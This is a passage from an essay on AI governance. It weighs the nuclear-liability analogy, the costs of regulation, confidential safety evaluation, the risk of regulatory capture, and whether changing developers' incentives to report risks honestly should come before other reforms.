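Kierans and colleagues compare frontier AI with nuclear power because an accident in either could cost more than the whole industry could pay. They argue that once such risks are visible, governments should settle who is liable without waiting for harm to occur. They acknowledge the objection that AI lacks the centralized control and clear physical limits of nuclear weapons, but reply that they are comparing it with power plants. Their comparison is still limited because engineers can describe in detail how a reactor melts down, while the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are much less clear.

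The premise also applies to only some uses of AI. A chatbot's wrong answer rarely endangers anyone, and a slightly mistaken demand forecast may only cost a utility some money. The case for intervening is much stronger where AI can operate dangerous equipment or break into the systems that control it.

### What changing the incentives would cost

Sacks warns that a regulatory agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI", would create long queues for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. In November he added that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, but businesses that make many small custom models could not. Amodei answered a similar complaint in August by saying that many rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most capable models.

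Kahn favors regulation. He writes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison is limited because opening a restaurant costs a tiny fraction of what training a frontier model does. Exemptions also carry risks. VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially those people can download and alter until few safeguards remain.

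Published findings could help attackers, which is one reason Anthropic gives, along with commercial sensitivity, for not publishing everything about its safety work. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information in confidence and publish their evidence and conclusions. This is sensible, but a company could use the danger of attacks as an excuse to hide something merely embarrassing. The evaluator should therefore decide what is too dangerous to publish, or at least be free to say it disagreed with the company's decision.

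Another worry is that compliance will become paperwork. When Amodei proposed in 2025 that states require transparency from AI companies, critics in the libertarian magazine Reason objected that 50 different laws would be burdensome. One critic, Matthew Mittelsteadt, thought the laws could "actually make models less legible". Lawyers who have to comply with 50 transparency laws have reason to choose the vaguest wording that satisfies all of them.

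Fukushima offers some support for this worry. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's nuclear governance system had encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath its formal procedures. More documentation alone would not have fixed this and might have made it worse.

Kierans and colleagues nevertheless recommend better documentation, including records of how and why a company weighed one risk against another. Such records are useful when someone can compare them with results. The reform in Gujarat made audit reports more accurate without requiring longer ones. A regulator that wants to avoid paperwork could spend less on descriptions of safety processes and more on repeating a few tests.

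Regulators also have interests of their own. Stigler's theory of capture applies to proposed reforms as well as to existing agencies, because an industry gains more from influencing an agency that has more power. Officials can also be too cautious, because people blame them for approving a product that causes a disaster but seldom notice when they delay a useful one. A government that wants to win a race with China may push them to be less cautious.

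Shifting the assessment of risk from a company to an agency therefore replaces one set of incentives with another. This can be an improvement if the incentives differ, because a bad finding is then suppressed only if it is inconvenient for several parties. The agency's design also matters a great deal. Japan's new nuclear regulator pursued the falsified data at Hamaoka even though the government wanted faster reactor restarts, but it needed a whistleblower to alert it.

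The premise about acceptable cost has the least direct evidence for AI of the five. The Gujarat experiment is encouraging, but it concerned factories. The bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which the Washington Examiner's article supports, would require verification of the most powerful models. Licensed verifiers would report to the government at least twice a year, and an attorney general could ask a court to block a product that the verifiers found too dangerous. Nobody knows what such a system would cost or how accurate its verifiers would be. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by testing different payment and assignment rules on different groups of developers or verifiers and comparing the results.

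### Three meanings of "must"

The claim that AI governance *must* address these incentives could mean that governments have a moral duty to do so. The five premises don't establish that duty, because they concern information, incentives and consequences, not what people owe each other. The argument would also need the premise that people whom a technology puts in serious danger are entitled to an honest account of the danger.

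Most people would probably accept that, particularly for infrastructure. A customer can stop using a chatbot, but someone who depends on a ventilator can't easily opt out of the local power grid. Even then, the duty might fall mainly on the developer. Governments could also meet their share in other ways, such as testing the systems themselves. The argument supports a moral duty only with these additions.

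"Must" could instead mean that other rules won't work unless governance changes the incentives. The argument supports this reading best. A ban on releasing dangerous models depends on someone reporting that a model is dangerous, and an insurer needs the same information to set a premium. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related point when it described OpenAI's proposed policy framework as a list of obligations that was really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Honest risk assessment is a plausible prerequisite for much of AI regulation.

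This applies only to rules that depend on the developer's own assessment. A water utility that can run its pumps by hand has some protection whether or not the AI's supplier was candid. An inspector can check that a hospital has a backup generator without asking how the hospital's software was tested. Even a rule that relies on a developer's reports may do some good while the incentives remain poor, as the imaginary law did when it stopped five of ten dangerous models.

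The argument doesn't support its strongest reading, which is that changing the incentives should take priority over other reforms. The six cases don't show whether better incentives would do more good than spending the same money on engineering or science. Some technical precautions would have helped even if the organizations had been just as reluctant to admit a danger. For example, Boeing could have made MCAS compare two sensors, and TEPCO could have put its backup generators on higher ground.

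AI may need scientific progress at least as urgently as better incentives. An evaluator with perfect incentives but poor tests will report that it doesn't know, which is better than false reassurance but of limited help to an official who has to decide whether to allow a release. Better tests are also of limited help if the developer can hide the results. Until someone compares the two kinds of reform directly, the sensible course is to pursue both, starting with the AI systems that could do the most harm.
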